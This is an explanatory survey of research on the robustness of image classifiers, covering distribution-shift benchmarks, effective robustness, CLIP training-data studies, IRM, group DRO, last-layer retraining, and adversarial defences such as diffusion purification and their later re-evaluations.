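Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how backgrounds affect accuracy. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes by computer and pasted the objects into other scenes. Their 1,137 backgrounds and objects from 918 classes allow about 14 million combinations. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower on plain backgrounds than on the original photographs. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time when shown only the background, compared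 with 0.1% for random guessing.

They then varied how closely the object was related to the background's original occupant. All 35 models, including CLIP, became less accurate as the relation became more distant, losing between 9 and 19 points in total. They measured relatedness using the final layers of ten trained classifiers, counting two classes as close if the classifiers used similar weights to recognise them. This risks circularity, since the networks under test may confuse the same classes that other networks place together. Measures built from independently trained image features showed the same decline, which partly addresses this concern. Distances between meanings in WordNet gave a different curve. The decline therefore follows visual similarity as networks learn it, not similarity of meaning in general.

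In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues also found errors in which many image patches still pointed to the right object, but the network failed to combine this evidence into the right answer.

### Networks that tie on the test

Two networks can have the same test score but behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. Many different rules can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one a network learns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

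D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that differed only in those random numbers. Within each set, scores were nearly identical on the standard test but varied more on harder tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. Choosing a network by its standard test score is therefore no better than choosing at random if the network will be used with the new camera. Collecting more test images of the usual kind would not help, because the networks really do perform equally well on them.

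### What the newer tests change

Most of the alternative tests keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. The figures in the last two columns of the table come from Volkov and colleagues, who ran each test on GPT-5.4 and on SigLIP2-g, a recent model trained on images and text.

| Test | What differs from ImageNet | Images tested | Both models gave the test's label | Estimated wrong labels |
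|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | 10,000 | 60% | 436 |
| ObjectNet | Objects on random backgrounds, rotated and seen from odd viewpoints | 18,574 | 58% | 436 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions | 30,000 | 72% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,889 | 56% | 2,861 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong | 7,500 | 40% | 433 |

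Each model's own accuracy is at least the percentage given, since either model may be right where the other is wrong. GPT-5.4 matches only 72.5% of ImageNet's original labels, so 60% on ImageNetV2 does not necessarily mean a large drop.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the labelling errors from the images on which the two models agreed. They counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label, compared this rate with the rate on ImageNet under the corrected labels, and attributed the excess to wrong labels in the newer test. They call the result a lower bound, but that holds only if the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets of images. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected images that mislead networks.

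ImageNet-R is the closest of the five to saturation. Figures in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) imply that the CLIP-style model EVA02-L-14 correctly labels about 90% of ImageNet-R images, compared with 95.6% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes.

ImageNet-C adds computer-generated noise, blur, fog, compression and similar effects to ImageNet pictures, at five strengths. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the benchmark no longer does what its makers intended, which was to test models on unfamiliar kinds of damage. Web photographs are sometimes already blurred or compressed, so these effects are not new to a model trained on web images, and recent models get similar scores.

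The replacement test uses six stranger distortions. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The pictures fall into 16 broad classes. A large model trained on web images scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures and averaged about 57% on the distorted ones. After further training on the same distortions, it averaged about 88%, so the distorted pictures still contain most of the information a classifier needs.

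Nineteen people took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds for each picture. The best model was far ahead of the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark. They were about level on the other three distortions, though people beat the models on the most extreme version of one of them. In earlier studies, people had been well ahead. The comparison uses the best of 58 models for each distortion, so it does not show that any one model matches people on all six. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means identical errors, agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4.

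Ordinary image damage can still cause errors, even though ImageNet-C is saturated. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Edits such as compression and brightness changes altered those numbers enough to make the programs less accurate.

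WILDS, released in 2021, gathers ten problems from real deployments. A model may have to find tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data, or identify animals photographed by newly installed cameras. These problems are closer to practice than any variant of ImageNet. But each has its own classes and its own measure of success, so an ImageNet model cannot be tested on them without retraining, and no single score summarises the results.

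### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that is better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted pictures too, which makes raw scores a poor measure of robustness. Rohan Taori and colleagues dealt with this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. They plotted the standard accuracy of ordinary models against their accuracy on a shifted test and fitted a line, after stretching the scales near 0% and 100%. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy, $\beta$, for any standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is what it achieves beyond the prediction:

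$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

In an example with invented numbers, the line predicts 67% on the shifted test for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the shifted test, so its effective robustness is +3 points. Model B scores 90% and 79%, so its effective robustness is zero, although it does better than Model A on both tests.

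A change can therefore raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse. Suppose engineers made model A by modifying a network that scored 85% on the standard test and 73% on the shifted pictures. The modification raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy on the shifted pictures by 3 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the shifted pictures relative robustness, and argue that a useful method has to improve both kinds of robustness.

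As of 2020, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among ordinary models, and most training methods designed for robustness left a network at or near the predicted accuracy. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts, had a correlation of only 0.24 between computed corruptions and ImageNetV2. The correlation between resistance to gradient-based attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

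There were exceptions. Adversarially trained networks gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test, but they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable ordinary networks. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network gained on both measures.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. On newly collected photographs, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for one trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million of Google's images. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to natural shifts would probably require new algorithms.

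CLIP models, which appeared the following year, lost about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

### Has CLIP learned more, or seen the test?

CLIP differed from earlier models in learning from captions instead of class labels, using a different loss and training on 400 million pictures from the web. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of these differences made it more robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. The model trained on captions had no more effective robustness than the one trained on labels. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but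 leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size alone as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images.

Varied training data might help a model learn more general features, or it might simply include pictures like those in the tests. The second is a serious possibility, because LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train CLIP models, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

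Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the suspicious pictures and trained CLIP again.

1. For each sketch in the test, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every picture from a web collection of about 200 million that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
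3. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

The procedure deleted 8.3 million images, leaving the web collection no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would score about 14%, so close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

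The same lead author's next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025), reached a much less favourable conclusion. It argues that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of picture. Mayilvahanan et al. sorted web images by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs, about 57 million of them. These models did consistently worse on drawings and other renditions than models trained on equally large random samples of web images, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions.

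The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different training images. The 2023 experiment deleted sketches of dogs that closely resembled those in the test, but left other sketches in place. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats, and what dogs look like from photographs. The later experiment removed almost every drawing. Together, the results suggest that CLIP can recognise new objects in a style it was trained on, but is much weaker in a style absent from its training data.

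Models sometimes fail to recognize a familiar object in a familiar style, even when they have seen both separately in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which classes appeared in which styles during training. Models had to train on a variety of styles to do well on new ones. In some set-ups, however, a model that had seen only some of the classes in a style did worse on the remaining classes in that style than a model that had never seen the style.

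LAION-C is the best evidence on the other side. Its distortions are rare on the web, and the best models still matched people on them. Some of those models may have seen collages and glitch art, so the distortions may not have been entirely new to them, but memory of similar pictures alone can't easily explain the result. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by removing anything that resembles LAION-C's distortions from a training set, as Mayilvahanan's team did for drawings, and then measuring how much performance drops.

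### More data or bigger models?

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They applied six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks laid over the image, objects moved to artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's renditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Despite the name, the changes were fixed in advance and not adapted to the model, so a low rate is not evidence that a model resists the gradient-based attacks used to measure robust accuracy.

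The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Larger models usually had more training data too (correlation 0.59), so each figure includes some of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of model size was still 12.5.

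The two-variable fit does not establish that data hardly matters, because the 36 models also differ in design, image resolution and training method, which the fit cannot correct for. Two CLIP models allow a closer comparison. They are the same size and were trained on data selected by the same method, but one was trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. The larger dataset lowered the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. One pair is weak evidence, but it agrees with the simple estimate and not with the joint one.

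The choice of images may matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest average rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it, but used about 155 times as much data. DINOv2 also differs in learning without labels or captions, so curation may not fully explain its result. Filtering can also do harm. A CLIP model trained on Apple's heavily filtered collection resisted colour changes well, but the densest circular mask fooled it on 87.7% of images, compared with 77.3% for the CLIP model trained on 2.5 billion less strictly filtered images. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

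Averages over many changes also hide severe failures. BEiTv2, a vision transformer, had an average attack success rate of 20.1% but failed on 69.0% of images under its worst mask.

Six people classified pictures under one of the hardest masks, choosing among ten classes. Each person saw 25 pictures at each level of opacity.

| Mask opacity (0–255) | People | DINOv2-B | ResNet-50 trained on a similar mask | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
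|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 52.1% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 26.2% |

Zimmerli and colleagues write that people were more robust at every level, but their figures show people ahead of the best models tested only at the strongest level. With 150 human answers per level, a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, though the 6-point gap at the strongest level is probably real. That gap may not hold for the best models available, because the comparison with people did not include DINOv2-G. On the full set of ImageNet classes, the same mask at full strength fooled DINOv2-G on only 18.3% of images, compared with 60.2% for DINOv2-B.

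### More scenes than any test can hold

Yuille and Liu argue that no fixed collection of photographs can be adequate, however large. A scene combines objects, positions, viewpoints, lighting and partial obstructions, and the possibilities multiply. Placing one of 100 kinds of object in each of five positions already gives 10 billion scenes from a single viewpoint. A test set will contain almost none of these, so in their view an average score on it may mean little. They make an exception for tasks such as reading medical scans, where the surroundings hardly vary. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

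A random sample of 10,000 scenes estimates average accuracy to within about 1 point, whether there are 14 million possible scenes or 10 billion, so the number of combinations is not a problem in itself. But nobody can draw a random sample of the scenes a network will encounter, and average accuracy barely reflects rare scenes that matter. Yuille and Liu point out that the datasets for self-driving cars almost never include a baby sitting in the road.

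In their essay in The Gradient, they also doubted that deep networks in their current form could ever handle so many combinations. The results on LAION-C suggest this was too pessimistic, but the steady decline across unfamiliar backgrounds in *How Far Is Too Far?* is the weakness they described. They proposed judging models by their worst cases, searching systematically through computer-generated scenes, and extending adversarial attacks from pixels to whole scenes, for example by placing one object in front of another. Recent benchmarks use several versions of this approach, which require very different amounts of resources.

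| Way of testing | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new photographs (ObjectNet) | People must take or find every picture and label it | Many things change at once, so causes are hard to identify |
| Recombine objects and backgrounds (*How Far Is Too Far?*) | Cutting out objects and repairing backgrounds, once | Pasted pictures can look artificial |
| Render scenes by computer | Building 3D models, then a number of pictures that multiplies with every factor | Rendered scenes may differ from photographs |
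| Search for a damaging change to the scene | Many runs of the model for each scene | Someone must check that the right answer has not changed |

Recombination is the easiest way to get many controlled pictures. Bersch and colleagues also used 30,000 more pictures to check whether visible edges around the pasted objects could explain the decline they found, but the decline remained.

Rendering gives the most control. *MAPS* (2026) uses it to test 20 networks trained on ImageNet in a controlled space of 3D scenes. But a complete search is practical only for a few factors. Ten settings each for viewpoint, lighting and distance require 1,000 images per object, and eight such factors would require 100 million.

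Taking the worst result over a fixed list of changes, as with BEiTv2 and the masks, requires no new runs, but it covers only the changes on the list. An open-ended search can find other failures, but it needs human judgement, because a network's mistake doesn't count as a failure if the change hides the object completely. Human judgements are hard to collect at this scale. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 participants. Even if each answer was for a different picture, they would cover less than a tenth of LAION-C's 131,000 pictures.

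## Which changes to data, training and architecture could make models more robust?

Some proposals are meant to stop networks from relying on misleading cues such as backgrounds, and others to make them resist deliberate attacks without adversarial training. The methods that have worked most reliably against misleading cues need someone to identify the cue in advance. Methods meant to find such cues automatically have rarely beaten well-tuned ordinary training. Two prominent alternatives to adversarial training lost much of their claimed robustness when other researchers attacked them properly.

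### Keeping only the cues that hold everywhere

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method now known as IRM. Ordinary training pools all the images and reduces the average loss. IRM separates images by environment, such as the country or camera they came from, and looks for cues that relate to the label in the same way in each environment.

Their example is a network that tells cows from camels. In one environment 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in another 90% do. To complete the example, suppose that there are as many camels as cows, and that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Suppose also that an animal's shape, which can be hard to make out, identifies it correctly 75% of the time in every environment.

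| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment with the grounds mostly swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow, sand means camel | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Judge by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours the background, which gives the right answer for 85% of the pooled images. IRM divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts cues, and a final classifier $w$, which uses them to predict the label. It minimises the total loss on condition that the same $w$ is best in every environment. A $\Phi$ that extracts only the background fails this condition, because the probability that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. A $\Phi$ that extracts shape meets it, because the probability that an animal with a cow's shape is labelled a cow is 0.75 in both.

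That condition is too hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's score. The gradient measures how much an environment's loss would fall if the network became slightly more or less confident, and it is zero if the confidence is already right for that environment.

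A background rule fitted to the pooled images gives a probability of 0.85, or a score of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. This probability is too high in the first environment, where the slope is $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) \approx 0.087$, and too low by the same amount in the second. The squared slopes add up to about 0.015, while the shape rule has no penalty. The summed losses are 0.85 for the background rule and 1.12 for the shape rule, so the background rule has the lower total if $\lambda$ is zero. With $\lambda = 100$, its total rises to 2.35, which is higher than the shape rule's.

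Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, in which a network must separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. The digit's colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 17.1% on the test and IRM scored 66.9%. An ordinary network given only grey digits scored 73.0%.

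Two environments were enough here because only one misleading cue varied. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that a linear version of IRM needs more environments than there are dimensions of misleading features. If background, lighting and camera each contribute one dimension, it needs at least four environments. They also showed that a non-linear network can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective, and give nearly the same answers as the ideal network in training, but behave like a network trained without IRM once the test environment differs enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM selects a predictor that does worse in new environments.

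### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with ordinary training under identical conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each divided into environments. One collection, PACS, is divided into photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back one environment and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

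No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The result depended on how they chose among the 20 settings.

| Images used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary / IRM | Average of all seven, ordinary / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
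| Images from the test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

Each Colored MNIST figure averages over three choices of test environment. IRM's advantage on this dataset almost vanishes when engineers choose settings without seeing the test environment. The cow example shows why, since held-out images from the training environments have the same misleading backgrounds. A network that relies on grass scores about 85% on them and one that relies on shape scores 75%, so choosing by accuracy on these images selects the wrong network. Even when engineers could use the test environment to choose settings, IRM averaged about 1.8 points below ordinary training across the other six collections.

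*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets DomainBed as showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, were more cautious. Their ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5% for the best published method, but they used a larger network than most earlier work and stronger data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images). They noted that rival methods might also improve with these changes.

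The results may be poor because the added penalties interfere with learning. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising a penalty together with the ordinary loss can leave the ordinary loss higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy in both familiar and new environments. It proposes reducing the penalty only in ways that keep the ordinary loss at its minimum.

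Recent comparisons still show no general advantage for IRM. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), IRM and ordinary training tied at 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on two other DomainBed collections. The paper's method, which looks for causal features, gained 2.1 to 4.2 points. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scored 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1% and the best method 87.3%. That method is a mixture-of-experts network, which sends different inputs through different parts, so the gain does not come from a new training objective alone.

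The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in collections of book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one set-up, they inserted a word that agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy on text like the training data.

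A shortcut that reverses completely is close to the best case for IRM, and both methods trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model. But the result confirms that the mechanism works when the environments expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. Finding useful environments when the shortcut is unknown remains an unsolved problem.

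David Lopez-Paz, who helped create both IRM and DomainBed, accepts in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that evidence that IRM outperformed ordinary training was limited. One explanation in the paper is that a class label contains only a few bits of information, too little to reveal which cue a network used.

### Training for the worst-off group

A more direct approach is to specify during training which images contradict the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network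 could misclassify all of them and still be right on 98.8% of the training set.

Group-robust training, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The procedure gives every group a weight. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network, with images from heavily weighted groups counting more.

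This did not work well at first. A large network can memorise all 4,795 images, including the 56 awkward ones, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to prioritise. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% accuracy on every training group but only 76.9% on the worst test group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it did no better than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by either stopping training early or penalising large weights much more heavily than usual. They also changed the procedure to put more emphasis on small groups, where performance falls most between training and test.

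| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling all four groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Preventing memorisation was not enough without the new objective. With a heavy penalty on large weights, ordinary training fit the larger groups at the expense of the smallest, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

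Equal sampling, a much simpler technique, achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds but was less reliable elsewhere. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where words such as "never" misleadingly suggest contradiction, it scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

The gains are large, but someone has to identify the shortcut and label every training image by group. Some methods avoid both steps. Grunenwald and colleagues describe one called JTT, which trains an ordinary network, notes which training examples it gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. This relies on the network getting those examples wrong because they contradict the shortcut, but it can also get examples wrong because they are mislabeled.

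### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary networks often learn the right features but give them too little weight. A network trained on Waterbirds represents both the bird and the background, but its last layer, which adds up the features to produce class scores, relies too heavily on the background.

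The remedy, deep feature reweighting, takes three steps.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the images, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a much smaller set in which the four groups are equally common.

As a simplified example, suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the original last layer gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't correlate with the type of bird, so the new layer gives it a weight near zero, and the same bird scores about +1.

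This method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 93% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, with a small fraction of the computation. It needs group labels only for the small balanced set. If the network has already learned the features it needs, engineers may not need a new way to train the whole network.

However, the last layer can only use information that reaches it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network sometimes discards important attributes in earlier layers. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all the layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. "Sufficient" was therefore too strong in the original claim, but the broader point holds because the network still contained the useful information.

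### An ensemble modelled on the eye

None of these methods was designed to resist an attacker who computes gradients. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposes a defence against such attacks. The defence is inspired by human vision, in which the eye constantly makes tiny movements and the brain receives detail at several scales.

The defence makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds small random shifts and noise, and stacks the copies into a single input. Simple classifiers attached to several layers of the network each make a prediction, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact. To stop any one classifier from dominating, the defence rescales the scores and then takes the median across classifiers. If five classifiers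 score a wrong class at 9, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 2.2 but the median is 1.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, close to the best models of the time. With some adversarial training, it reported about 78%, which would have been a record. The attacks also changed images in ways that looked to people like the target class, which seemed to be evidence that the network saw images more as people do.

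Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year. Its random shifts make each gradient noisy, and its median passes back almost no gradient from most of the classifiers. Both effects hide the direction an attacker needs without removing the weakness. The researchers used standard adaptive techniques, such as averaging gradients over many random draws, to cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% for a CIFAR-10 version and from 48% to 14% for a CIFAR-100 version.

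Those are the corrected figures. In the 2025 note on implementation errors, Fort showed that the original attack code allowed changes well beyond the 8/255 budget. Fort also argued that some successful attacks within the budget had altered what people saw in the picture. That is a fair reason not to count every successful attack as a failure of the network, but adversarially trained networks face the same test, and the best still keep more than 70% accuracy. The defence is somewhat robust, but far less so than its makers claimed.

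### Cleaning the picture first

Purification tries to remove the attack from the picture instead of changing the classifier. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds random noise to the picture, has the diffusion model remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise must be strong enough to drown out the attacker's small change without erasing the object.

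Weili Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that this defence gave about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The following year, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked it with better gradient estimates and reduced its robust accuracy to about 47%. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers evaluate defences, reports that the defence failed completely in tests by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, and that another group independently confirmed the result.

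Cleaning a picture can take dozens of steps, and the earlier tests computed gradients through those steps incorrectly, which misdirected the attacks. They also cleaned each attacked picture only once, although the result depends on random noise. If an attacked picture gets past 30% of random cleanings, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a majority vote over many cleaned copies helps against repeated attempts, but Kassis and colleagues defeated that version too.

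The same kind of denoiser does work in a defence with a provable guarantee. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others placed a diffusion model in front of a classifier and applied randomised smoothing, which certifies the majority answer over many noisy copies of an input. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in the original 2019 experiments. Hidden gradients cannot inflate the certified accuracy, because it is calculated from the classifier's votes on the noisy copies and not from failed attacks. The guarantee still covers only very small changes per pixel.

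### Models built from parts

Another response to fragile networks is to give models an explicit representation of how scenes are put together. The robust machine learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that machines rely on statistical shortcuts and so do not really understand how objects make up a scene or which causal relations govern it. The group is working on architectures and training methods that build in assumptions inspired by human cognition.

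Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu made a similar case in The Gradient in 2019. When researchers edited a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and birds are common in jungles. Yuille and Liu propose compositional models, which represent an object as parts in a certain arrangement. A model that has learned the parts of a monkey and how they fit together should recognise them in combinations absent from its training data. They concede that such models are hard to train because they must learn both the parts and the rules for combining them.

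Adam Kortylewski, Yuille and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with a network for recognising partly hidden vehicles. It keeps the early layers of an ordinary network but replaces the final ones with two models, one of which parts of each vehicle appear at each position and a general one of whatever blocks the view. At each position, the network uses whichever model fits the image better.

Suppose a tree hides six of the ten positions where a car's parts should be. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so higher is better.

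| | Car model | Bus model | Obstruction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 4 visible positions | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Each of 6 hidden positions | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Total using only the vehicle model | −52 | −46 | |
| Total using the better explanation at each position | −22 | −34 | |

With the vehicle models alone, a car partly hidden by a tree is classified as a bus if the bark looks slightly more like a bus. The obstruction model makes the hidden positions count equally for both vehicles, so the visible parts correctly identify the car. In the experiments, this design was much more accurate than standard networks when an obstacle covered most of the vehicle. But vehicles suit this kind of model unusually well because they are rigid and keep their parts in predictable places. Success with vehicles does not establish that the method would work for a thousand classes of objects that bend and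 change shape.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, and any cue that separates the classes will do. A generative classifier learns how probable the image would be under each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

To model pictures of cows well, a generative classifier has to account for the legs and head as well as the grass, so it cannot ignore shape just because the background predicts the label. Researchers can turn a diffusion model into such a classifier by adding noise to a picture and having the model predict that noise once for each possible label. The classifier then chooses the label with the smallest prediction error.

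Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak reported in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that generative classifiers achieved state-of-the-art results on five standard image and text tests of distribution shift. They did so without group labels or a specialised training objective, which is an advantage over group DRO. However, they need a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes and 100 noisy copies per class, a simple version would run a large network 100,000 times to label one picture.

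Some researchers also claim that generative classifiers resist attack. In 2023 Huanran Chen and colleagues reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against perturbations of up to 8/255, for a classifier built from a single diffusion model. This was slightly higher than the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks. The result should be treated with caution because an attack on this classifier has to handle randomness and compute gradients through many runs of a diffusion model, which is where earlier evaluations of purification went wrong.

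### Marcus's programme and the case for scale

The broadest proposal of this kind is *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus wanted systems that apply their knowledge reliably in new situations, and thought that larger networks and more data would not produce them. The paper recommends hybrid systems, which combine learning from data with explicitly manipulating symbols, as in algebra or computer programs. These systems would have a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, some of it built in, and procedures for reasoning with it. They would also keep an internal model of the situation. If such a system were told that someone had moved a cup from a table to a cupboard, it would update its record of the cup's location and use that record to answer later questions, without having to predict likely words.

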